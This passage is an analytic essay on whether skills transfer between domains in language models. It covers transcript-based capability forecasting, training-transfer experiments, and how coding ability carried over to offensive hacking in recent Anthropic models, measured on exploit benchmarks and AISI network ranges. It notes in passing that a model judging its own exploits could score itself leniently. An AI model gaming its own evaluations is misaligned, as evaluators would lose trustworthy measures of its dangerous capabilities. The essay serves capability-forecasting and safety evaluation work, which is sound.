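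The researchers based the prediction only on transcripts of easy tasks that the model had solved correctly. A language model acting as judge read two correct solutions to the same task and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model. The researchers used comparisons between older models, whose capabilities they knew, to work out how large a difference in capability the judge's choices implied, then applied this to comparisons between old and new models. The baseline was to assume that every new model would match the average of the older ones.

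The judge's mean squared error averaged 0.26 across the four domains, compared with 1.37 for the baseline. In the test between domains, the researchers used transcripts from one domain to predict capability in another. The errors for the two domains closest to dangerous capabilities were as follows.

| Transcripts used | Squared error for coding | Squared error for cyber |
|---|---|---|
| The same domain | 0.14 | 0.26 |
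| Cyber for coding, coding for cyber | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| None (baseline) | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Coding transcripts predicted cyber capability almost as well as cyber transcripts did. Mathematics transcripts had 4.4 times the error of cyber transcripts, and science transcripts had 3.6 times. For predicting coding capability, the corresponding ratios were 18 for mathematics and 11 for science. No prediction from mathematics or science was significantly better than the baseline, and mathematics was slightly worse than the baseline at predicting coding.

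Prediction worked much better in the opposite direction. Coding and cyber transcripts predicted mathematical and scientific capability about as well as mathematics and science transcripts did, with errors between 0.08 and 0.31. So closeness, at least as measured here, depends on the direction. A single distance between two domains can't represent this, because it would be the same both ways.

The asymmetry could mean that coding and hacking involve the reasoning needed for mathematics plus other skills, such as using tools, which would fit the shared-skills view. But it could also come from what the transcripts contain. Tool use makes up about half of a coding or cyber transcript, and the mathematics and science transcripts have none. Hiding the tool use in cyber transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in a smaller set of tasks, though hiding it in coding transcripts made almost no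 difference. The judge was also less reliable within mathematics, so it may have learned less from the mathematics transcripts.

Coding and cyber resemble each other in both subject and format, so the result doesn't show whether the local view or the shared-skills view is right. The researchers give a similar reason why their method works best in these two domains. To separate the explanations, they would need tasks with and without tools in the same subject. They also didn't test persuasion, which would differ in both subject and format.

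Even the better predictions are fairly rough. A squared error of 0.33 corresponds to a typical miss of nearly 0.6 on the capability scale, while the measured cyber capabilities of the early 2026 models spanned only about 1.0. The judge can also be wrong for superficial reasons. In one example, it preferred the solution with a fuller derivation and failed to detect a mistake in that derivation.

A more serious problem appeared when the researchers applied the method to early 2025, when many developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Judges calibrated on older models underestimated the mathematical capability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error to 3.37, still very large. A forecasting method that fails when developers change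 how they train models could miss the capability increases that matter most, and in this case it would have made the models look safer than they were.

The study's method also can't give a forecast before training, because it requires transcripts from the finished model. But an evaluator could use it on transcripts of a new model's ordinary programming work to help decide how securely to contain the model during a hacking test. A further test gave encouraging results for this use. With reasoning hidden, the judge beat the baseline on coding for all six commercial models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

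### Correlation and cause

None of these comparisons between models can show that training in one domain improves performance in the other. Suppose three developers give their models 100, 200 and 300 hours of coding practice and 10, 20 and 30 hours of hacking practice, respectively. Even if each skill depends only on its own practice, the models that score higher on coding will also score higher on hacking. But if a fourth developer gave a model 300 hours of coding practice and no hacking practice, its hacking score would not improve.

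Training computation is one likely common cause of high scores across domains. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.965 between training computation and general capability among base models. Among chat models, computation predicted hazardous cyber knowledge about as well as general capability did. A developer with more computation can train a larger model on more text of every kind, including text about security. The scores therefore fit both the local view, in which a strong general factor can result from everyone training on nearly everything, and the general view, in which it results from a shared ability to solve problems.

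A weak correlation wouldn't rule out carry-over either. If every developer gave its models the same amount of coding practice, that practice could greatly improve their hacking without explaining any of the differences in their hacking scores. Because developers have limited budgets, some might specialise in coding and others in hacking. The two scores could then be negatively correlated even if each kind of practice helped with both.

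A company that plans to train its next model much as other companies have trained theirs can reasonably use the correlation between coding and hacking scores, because the common causes will probably still be present. If the model's coding score is higher, the company should expect a higher hacking score, whether or not one causes the other. There is much less reason to rely on the correlation if the company plans to leave security material out of the training, because that material may be one of the causes. It would then need results from otherwise identical models trained on different material.

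## What training experiments show about transfer between domains

Researchers test whether training in one domain affects performance in others by training identical copies of a model on different domains, then testing every copy on all of them. Scores from finished commercial models can't show this because they don't separate cause from correlation. Researchers have run many of these experiments since 2025, mostly on small open models and always on harmless subjects, so the results are only indirect evidence about hacking and persuasion.

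### Four domains, tested in both directions

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each on 5,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles). They used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each problem. The logic problems were riddles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles were of 36 other kinds. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained on each test during training.

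| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so it helps to divide each gain by the gain that direct training produced on the same test. Logic training raised mathematics scores 94 percent as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training raised logic scores only 12 percent as much as logic training did. Between mathematics and puzzles, the figures are 71 percent in one direction and 14 percent in the other. As with the coding and mathematics transcripts, a single distance between two domains can't by itself explain why transfer differs by direction.

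Someone who still believed in a single distance could reply that mathematics is simply easy to improve in this model, and that distance only determines which sources help a given target most. Reading down the columns tests this. Science helped mathematics more than puzzles did, mathematics helped puzzles more than science did, and puzzles helped science more than mathematics did. If *d* is the distance between two domains, it follows that

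*d*(mathematics, science) < *d*(mathematics, puzzles) < *d*(puzzles, science) < *d*(science, mathematics)

The first and last distances are the same, which is a contradiction because no distance can be smaller than itself. However, two of the three comparisons depend on differences of less than three points, and the four copies' first scores on the mathematics test ranged from 36.4 to 41.8 percent even though all four started from the same model. With one run per domain, the contradiction could be noise. The large differences between directions are harder to dismiss as noise, and they mean that a forecaster has to know how readily the target domain improves as well as how close the source domain is to it.

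Yang and colleagues suspect that the model improved more readily at mathematics than at logic and puzzles because it had seen far more mathematics in pretraining. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the pretraining data, and they say they can't separate this explanation from others.

They also trained copies on two domains in succession. The copy that learned mathematics and then science finished with 83.3 percent in mathematics and 40.8 percent in science. In the reverse order, the scores were 77.8 and 25.4 percent. (These scores aren't comparable with the gains in the table, probably because the testing procedure differed.) Mathematics training had raised the untrained model's science score by 9 points, but it lowered the science score of a model already trained on science by 12.9 points. Carry-over between two domains therefore also depends on what the model has already learned.

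Mixing the domains avoided much of this damage. A copy trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored 95.4 percent on logic. A copy trained on logic alone scored 88.1 percent, and one trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored 63.8 percent.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Breaking into a network takes many actions, unlike answering set questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with three and seven billion parameters to act in one of five simulated environments, then tested them in all five. The smaller models gained 51 points on average in the environment they had trained in, and the larger ones gained 41. Both gained only about 3 points in the other four environments, which is roughly what the local view predicts.

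Transfer was strong between some particular environments, though the averages don't show it. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in an online shop by 18.5 points, while training in the shop raised its search score by only 2.1. In a case that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained agent pasted its entire instruction into the shop's search box, while the agent trained on search looked for the key details and found the right item. Both tasks require writing good queries, although this shared skill evidently helps more in going from search to shopping than the reverse.

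One of the environments, a grid world called BabyAI, lists the valid actions at every step. After training there, the larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the agent becoming dependent on the list. Training in the shop raised the BabyAI score by 12.2 points. The distance between the two domains might explain a lack of benefit, but it doesn't explain why the shopping score fell. The smaller model, given the same BabyAI training, improved at shopping by 13.1 points.

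Greater improvement in the domain a model trains on doesn't guarantee greater improvement in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), doubling the training on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, nearly doubled the gain at Sokoban, from 35.7 to 68.4 points. Success at online shopping rose from 34.0 to 36.9 percent, but success fell from 20.0 to 17.5 percent at household tasks and from 13.0 to 9.7 percent at simulated science experiments.

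### Mathematics and programming

Researchers have studied mathematics and programming more than any other pair, and their results conflict. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone significantly improved programming. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) finds that training on either subject improved the other. But *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics often made models worse at programming. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training only on code generalised much less well than training only on mathematics.

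The starting model alone may explain why the studies conflict, although they also differ in data and methods. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. On many tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Only Gemma had already been through post-training, so the difference may reflect the stage of training more than the model family.

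The choice of units can also change which direction of transfer looks stronger. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to select the best of several proposed mathematics solutions, and another to select the best of several programs. The gains below are over the same model without this training, when choosing among its own solutions.

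| Selection training | Mathematics, average of three tests | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| On mathematics | +13.9 | +1.7 |
| On programs | +4.7 | +2.1 |

Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that selection skill transfers better from mathematics to programming than the other way round. Training on mathematics produced 82 percent of the programming gain that direct training did, while training on programs produced 34 percent of the corresponding mathematics gain. But measured in points, training on programs improved mathematics performance more than training on mathematics improved programming performance. Points are probably more useful for forecasting danger, because the danger depends on how capable the model becomes, regardless of how much direct training might have added.

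The results may also reflect the quality of the training more than its subject. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that the tests for marking programs can pass faulty ones and fail good ones, whereas a computer can check a mathematical answer more reliably. The copy trained on programs may therefore have had worse feedback.

### From office work to software engineering

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model, the largest in these experiments, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the share of problems it solved on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. The share it solved of office tasks held back for testing rose from 10.0 to 27.5 percent.

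After training, the model solved 77 of the 731 software problems that it had previously failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that it used to solve. Luck on individual problems is unlikely to explain a difference this large. But the model was trained only once, so it is unknown whether a second training run would give the same result.

After training, the model ran formal tests in 73.3 percent of its attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one problem, the original model rewrote part of a program and checked the new functions, but never looked for other code that still called the old ones. The trained model found those calls and updated them. In an office task, the original model mistook an extract of 44 books for a library's full catalogue, while the trained model confirmed that its data was complete before using it.

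This is some of the best evidence for the shared-skills view, because checking one's work is useful in both domains and a comparison of subject matter would miss it. However, Ritchie and colleagues chose their examples from problems that only the trained model solved, so the examples illustrate the improvement but don't show how common each habit was. The researchers suggest that the training helped the model apply what it had learned in pretraining, since office tasks could hardly have taught it the conventions of particular software projects.

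The researchers didn't train another copy of the model on an equal amount of software tasks, so training on office tasks may be an inefficient way to improve at software. It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Before the reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. This may have given it good working habits that Kimi had acquired partly from software. Testing the model after the imitation stage and again after the reinforcement learning would help settle this. Independent replication would also be valuable, because the researchers work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data.

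### When the teacher matters more than the subject

A teacher model can pass on skills unrelated to the questions it teaches from. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model rates each fragment by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Training then makes the student write more like the teacher. Some teachers had the same origin as the student and were usually further-trained versions of it. Others came from a different base model.

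Students that shared an origin with their teacher came close to its level in programming after practising only on mathematics questions, and close to its level in mathematics after practising on programming or science questions. When the teacher had a different origin, the subject of the questions mattered much more, and mathematics questions improved programming far less than programming questions did. Stronger teachers didn't always produce stronger students. Light-R1-14B was clearly better at mathematics than Polaris-7B but produced a weaker student. Li and colleagues think this was because Light-R1-14B's way of writing was too different from the student's.

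One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was worse at science than its student and lowered the student's science score whether the training questions were about science or mathematics. Another, Nemotron-1.5B, raised the score in both cases. In mathematics, questions the teacher never answered correctly were as useful for training as those it always answered correctly.

These experiments show that a list of training subjects can badly understate what a distilled model has learned. They don't show that practising mathematics makes a model good at programming, because the student's programming skill came from a teacher that already had it. A developer who says a model practised only on mathematics should also say which model taught it. The experiments covered reasoning and instruction following, and Li and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for agents that use tools.

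### New skill, elicited skill or better presentation

When a model improves in a domain it didn't train on, it may have learned a new skill. It may also have had the skill since pretraining and become more reliable at using it, which researchers call elicitation. Or its ability may be unchanged, and it now puts answers in the required format or works longer before stopping.

Some of the gains in Yang and colleagues' table probably come from models learning to give answers in the required format. Their science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. The untrained model scored about 10 percent, presumably because it often failed to finish or gave an answer that the marking program couldn't read. The copies trained on mathematics and logic reached 19.6 and 21.5 percent, still below guessing, so their gains are no evidence that they got better at science. The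 copy trained on puzzles reached 29.2 percent, only slightly above guessing.

To rule out this explanation, researchers can show the untrained model examples of the format, or train another copy on very easy problems in that format. Li and colleagues did something similar by training student models on grade-school arithmetic. This still produced over 80 percent of the usual gain from distillation, so most of that gain can't have depended on advanced mathematics in the questions. To control for persistence, researchers should compare models under the same limits on time and output length. *GlyphBench* (2026) does this by taking copies of one model trained on games, mathematics or code and testing them on identical reasoning problems with the same output limits.

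The usual test for elicitation is to give the untrained model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *r* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

pass@*N* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly fail a single test, but it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. *ROSS* (2026) gives an example of such unreliable skill. A 35-billion-parameter model attempted 98 hard mathematics problems that its earlier versions had sometimes solved. It succeeded on 37.7 percent of single attempts but solved 99 percent of the problems within 32 attempts.

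Cheng and colleagues compared their models' scores on one attempt and over 1,024 attempts, before and after training. The most common pattern was a higher score on one attempt and a lower score over 1,024. Training had made the model more reliable on a narrower range of problems. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task, training Qwen on mathematics raised both scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on one attempt and from 34.0 to 51.0 percent over 1,024.

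The BoxNet result looks like a new skill, but Cheng and colleagues show that it needn't be. In their mathematical account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training keeps the strategies that the source domain favours, in their original proportions, and drops the rest:

chance of a valid strategy after training = *P*₀(favoured and valid) / *P*₀(favoured)

*P*₀ is the probability that the model would have chosen such a strategy on the target problem before training. Suppose it would have chosen strategy A half the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and the source domain favours A and B. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on the target problem then rises from 30 to 37.5 percent if only B works there, but falls from 20 percent to zero if only C does. The model can therefore gain in one domain and lose in another without learning any new strategy, and two models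 with different initial preferences can respond in opposite ways to the same training. The account relies on idealised assumptions, including a fixed list of strategies.

Cheng and colleagues also looked directly for new strategies, and found that 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers took an approach that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may still have been capable of some of these approaches, because a model that uses an approach 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of not using it in 16 attempts. A stricter test would use a skill that pretraining can't have covered, such as proving results in a formal system invented for the experiment.

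How quickly scores rise in other domains is another clue to what a model has learned. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on other tools. The developers attribute the gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction, so it may have been learning what the exercise required while using knowledge it already had.

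An elicited skill can do as much harm as a new one, but it is easier to forecast because evaluators can look for it beforehand. A score of zero on a single attempt gives little assurance that the skill is absent. If a model breaks into a test system once in a thousand attempts before post-training, its developer should take seriously the possibility that ordinary training will make it succeed much more often.

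### What small models can tell us about frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and size can change the result. Training on BabyAI made a small model better at shopping tasks and a larger one worse. In *CrossEnv* (2026), models learned workflows of up to 14 tool calls and were then tested on longer ones. Models with four and eight billion parameters improved on workflows of 24 to 28 calls, while one with 1.7 billion got worse on these late in training. Larger models may generalize better, but results from three small model sizes are weak evidence of what a frontier model will do.

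The effects could be smaller or larger in frontier models than in small ones. A frontier model already knows how to format an answer and use common tools, so it can't gain much from learning these again. But it has also learned far more in pretraining, which leaves more for later training to elicit. Developers also train frontier models on many domains, and mixing domains removed much of the interference that Yang and colleagues found. The losses in small models are therefore weak evidence that training a frontier model on software will make it worse at something dangerous.

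Extrapolation can fail even within a single training run. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to scores from the first 200 steps of training on mathematics and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning. They extended to less than twice the computation used to fit the curves, so applying a figure from a small model to a system hundreds of times larger would be much riskier.

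The experiments show that a model can improve in a domain left out of its post-training, and the office-work result suggests that this is also true of fairly large models. To estimate the size of the effect, a developer would have to repeat the experiment on its own models, training several copies at each of several increasing sizes, some with the source domain and some without. The tests should include hacking and persuasion, which none of these studies tested.

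## How far general and coding skill has carried over to offensive hacking

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack. Yet the model's hacking skill was the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding it from general sale and offering it only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and often turn them into working attacks with very little human steering. If Anthropic's statement about training is accurate, the best hacking model of its time learned to hack as a by-product of other training.

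Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 71 percent of 250 attempts on a formal version of the same task. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview also gained full control of Chrome's JavaScript engine with 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so with any of the flaws when run with the same testing software.

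General ability rose sharply at the same time. Anthropic combined its internal tests into a single capability scale and found that its models were improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. Carry-over would produce this pattern, but so would models learning more of everything, including hacking. The claim "not explicitly trained" is also weak, because a large collection of programming exercises probably includes some fixes for security flaws even if nobody picked them for that reason.

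### A model kept away from cyber tasks

Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, is a better test case because Anthropic says more about its training and it has an ordinary predecessor, Opus 4.8, for comparison. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes the weaker claim that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on them. That claim could be true even if nobody had looked for cyber tasks and removed them, which intentionally avoiding them would require.

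Opus 5 was nearly as good at ordinary work as the best models available. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls it state of the art on tests of coding and office work. Anthropic also found it comparable to Mythos 5, the June 2026 successor to Mythos Preview, on many tests of general capability and ahead on some. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards that block hacking.

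Anthropic gave all three models the same four tests, with safeguards switched off.

The OSS-Fuzz test measures how well a model finds unknown flaws. The model gets one of about 830 entry points into open-source software, drawn from 228 projects, and no hint about where a flaw might be. A crash caused by a memory error scores 0.2, the ability to write to memory that should be out of reach scores 0.4, and two further levels lead up to 1.0 for hijacking the order in which the program runs its instructions. Any score above zero means the model found a flaw, and 1.0 means it got most of the way to a working attack.

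The Firefox test starts later in the process, with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. The crashes fall into 50 categories, and the model gets five attempts at each. It has to choose a promising crash and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It earns half marks for gaining control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values a program is working on. The test leaves out some of the browser's real defences.

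ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, which shows roughly where to look. A program checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Each model attempted each flaw five times under each of two conditions, for 410 runs per model. In one condition, the model was urged to continue if it stopped early.

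CyScenarioBench, from the company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, in stages that depend on one another. The network has responsive monitoring and simulated employees, some warier than others. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, and Anthropic used nine of them.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
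| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top scores | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The last column shows how far Opus 5 had moved from its predecessor's score towards that of Mythos 5:

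share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For Firefox, this is (131 − 22) / (221 − 22), or 55 percent.

Anthropic's system cards give conflicting OSS-Fuzz results for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that Opus 4.8 scored on 61.5 percent of targets. The Opus 4.8 card reports that the model *failed* to score on 61.5 percent, which matches the 38.5 percent success rate in the Opus 5 card. The Mythos 5 card probably swapped the success and failure rates. Using the Mythos 5 card's figure would lower the share of the gap closed only from 99 to 97 percent.

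### Where Opus 5 falls short

The OSS-Fuzz results support Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trails it at exploiting them. Anthropic also cites the Firefox results as evidence. These show the stage of exploitation at which each model got stuck, but not how well it finds flaws, because the test supplies the crashes.

| Firefox attempts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
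|---|---|---|---|
| Reached register control or better | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Went on to a full exploit | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Share of those attempts completed | 13% | 60% | 98% |

Opus 5 gained register control almost as often as Mythos 5. Nearly all of the difference between them was in how often they turned that control into a working exploit.

The other tests show a similar but milder pattern. On ExploitBench, when urged to continue, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 of the 16 capabilities, Opus 5 averaged 10.14 and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80. Opus 5 therefore closed 87 percent of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, compared with 75 percent for full exploits. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic published a complete breakdown of scores for Mythos Preview, which earned 1.0 on 12 targets and 0.8 on four. Opus 5 earned 1.0 on four targets and 0.8 on six, and Opus 4.8 earned neither score on any target. Opus 5 therefore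 closed a third of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in targets scored 1.0, and 63 percent of the gap in targets scored either 0.8 or 1.0.

General and coding skill carried over almost completely to finding a flaw and to the early stages of exploiting it, but less to the later stages, so a simple division between finding and exploiting is too coarse. This fits the earlier breakdown of a network intrusion, in which specialist exploitation technique was the only component that training on software repair hardly improves.

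The percentages can also understate how much the last stage changed. Opus 4.8 produced full exploits on ExploitBench in only 2 of 410 runs. Opus 5 produced about fifty times as many, while Mythos 5 produced only a third more than Opus 5. A forecaster who had concluded that Opus 4.8 couldn't write such exploits would have badly underestimated its successor. A rare success can mean that a model already has the skill but is unreliable at it, as was often the case in the training experiments on small models.

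The Firefox result may be a limited measure of exploitation skill in general. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from, so the 250 attempts covered far fewer than 250 separate problems. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also converged on those flaws, the difference between 131 and 221 may mostly reflect how reliably each model could exploit them.

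### The network ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which differs from Anthropic's overall judgement. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model starts with some access and has to reach a set goal, such as stealing data.

On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10, but ten attempts each are too few to show that Opus 5 is better. No model has completed the attack on Doing Life, a similar network with antivirus software and other basic protections. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. On Cooling Tower, an industrial control system, only Mythos Preview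 has succeeded, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 failed there but completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

The difference from the exploitation tests probably arises because AISI builds the ranges around outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these weaknesses, link them across several machines and keep going when something fails, which requires much less of the low-level memory work that ExploitBench measures. Most of the skill needed is close to systems administration and debugging, which a good coding model has practised. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had already reported continued improvement on isolated security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

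CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation, because it also consists of long operations, yet Opus 5 closed only 41 percent of the gap. Perhaps Opus 5 is worse at avoiding notice, which matters more on CyScenarioBench because its monitoring responds to the attacker, while AISI's ranges only record suspicious activity. But the benchmark's nine scenarios are too few to support much of an argument. Going from never solving one of them to always solving it would raise a model's average by 11 points, more than the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

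Mixing scores from different versions of the test would give yet another answer. Epoch AI lists 36.7 percent for Mythos 5 and 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8, taken from Anthropic's launch post and presumably based on a different selection of scenarios from Opus 5's 33.7 percent. Combining the three scores would wrongly suggest that Opus 5 had closed 85 percent of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

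Opus 5's card gives no score for Opus 4.8 on The Last Ones, so the card doesn't show how much of that ability was new. For judging danger, though, the level of ability matters more than the gain. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and that Mythos 5 could do this about equally well. A forecaster who looked only at exploit development would have expected Opus 5 to be clearly less dangerous than Mythos 5 on such networks. AISI adds that its ranges have no active defenders and that a larger computing budget would probably have raised the scores.

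### Is Mythos 5 a fair yardstick?

The meaning of "share of the gap closed" depends on how Mythos 5 learned to hack. If Anthropic trained it on hacking tasks, the table shows roughly how much of the benefit of that training a model can get without it. If Anthropic didn't, the gap has another cause, such as model size, and closing 31 percent of it doesn't show a limit on carry-over.

Anthropic says it trained Mythos 5 on a mixture of web text, other datasets and material written by other models, then trained it further to be a good assistant. Neither that description nor the card's account of the model's hacking results says whether any training was aimed at cyber tasks. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists the model's size, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

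Two of Anthropic's public statements are hard to reconcile. It said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that the company says it deliberately kept Opus 5 weak at exploitation by avoiding such training. If neither model was trained specifically to hack, the lack of that training can't explain why Opus 5 is worse. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview's general training included some hacking tasks, though not with the aim of teaching it to hack, and that Anthropic removed such tasks for Opus 5. Both statements would then be true, but Mythos Preview's hacking skill would be less of a by-product of general ability than the first statement suggests.

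Another possibility is that larger models are better at exploitation. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks the most dangerous tasks need something only Mythos-class models have, and attributes part of Opus 5's shortfall to its lack of cyber training. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads), while Fable 5 costs $10. A lower price suggests a smaller model, but prices also depend on demand and on how efficiently a company runs its computers.

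Exposure to published material about the flaws could matter as much to Opus 5's results as training on related tasks. Its training data extend to May 2026, by which time the ExploitBench and Firefox flaws had been patched. The ExploitBench flaws come from a public collection of exploits, so the data may include accounts of how to attack some of them. If Opus 4.8's training data ended earlier, some of Opus 5's improvement could come from the newer material. Recall can't explain everything, because Cheng, Lucas and colleagues describe a case in which Mythos Preview carried out an unpublished attack that one of the benchmark's creators had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

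Opus 5 also trained on material from other models, which Anthropic doesn't name. If Mythos Preview wrote some of it, Opus 5 might have gained hacking skill from text that wasn't about hacking, much as Li and colleagues' student models gained programming skill from mathematics questions. Part of Opus 5's improvement would then have come from Mythos Preview, which is better at hacking. This is speculative, but Anthropic could settle it by naming the models.

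Anthropic also deliberately tried to reduce hacking skill in Opus 4.7. If some of that effect persisted in Opus 4.8, the baseline for this comparison, Opus 5's gain would look larger than it should.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are therefore rough substitutes for a copy of Opus 5 that differs only in its training on hacking tasks.

### Who ran the tests, and which ones are too easy

Anthropic ran every test in the main table. It also developed OSS-Fuzz, and built the Firefox test in a collaboration with Mozilla, the browser's maker. The company had a commercial interest in finding its models poor at exploitation, because it can sell such models to the public with looser restrictions. There is no sign that this affected the scores, and Anthropic published results that were awkward for it, including AISI's. ExploitBench is the easiest to trust, because a program does the marking and its developers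 verified Anthropic's runs of earlier Claude models. In ExploitGym, another test, the model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on that test when both had a two-hour limit, but a model could score higher by judging itself leniently.

A test can also be too easy to separate the models. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. These scores are 5.7 points apart, so a two-point error in a third model's score would shift its position between them by 35 percent of the gap. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym because it is saturated, meaning the best models already score about as high as the test allows.

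The 99 percent figure for finding flaws might have the same weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, shows that the model is clearly better than Mythos 5 at exploitation but no better at finding flaws.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz: any score | OSS-Fuzz: top scores | Firefox: full exploits | ExploitBench: full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 | 99 |
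| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 | 132 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 | 222 |

Mythos Preview had scored 76.7 percent in the first column, so four models of different strength are within about three points of one another. Every target has at least one known crash, so a perfect score should be possible in principle. Something other than skill, perhaps the time limit or faulty targets, may be keeping these models at about 80 percent. If so, Mythos 5 could be better at finding flaws than Opus 5 without the test showing it. But a ceiling wouldn't explain why Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets as its predecessor, which scored 38.5 percent. Anthropic says Opus 5 did this without any targeted training.

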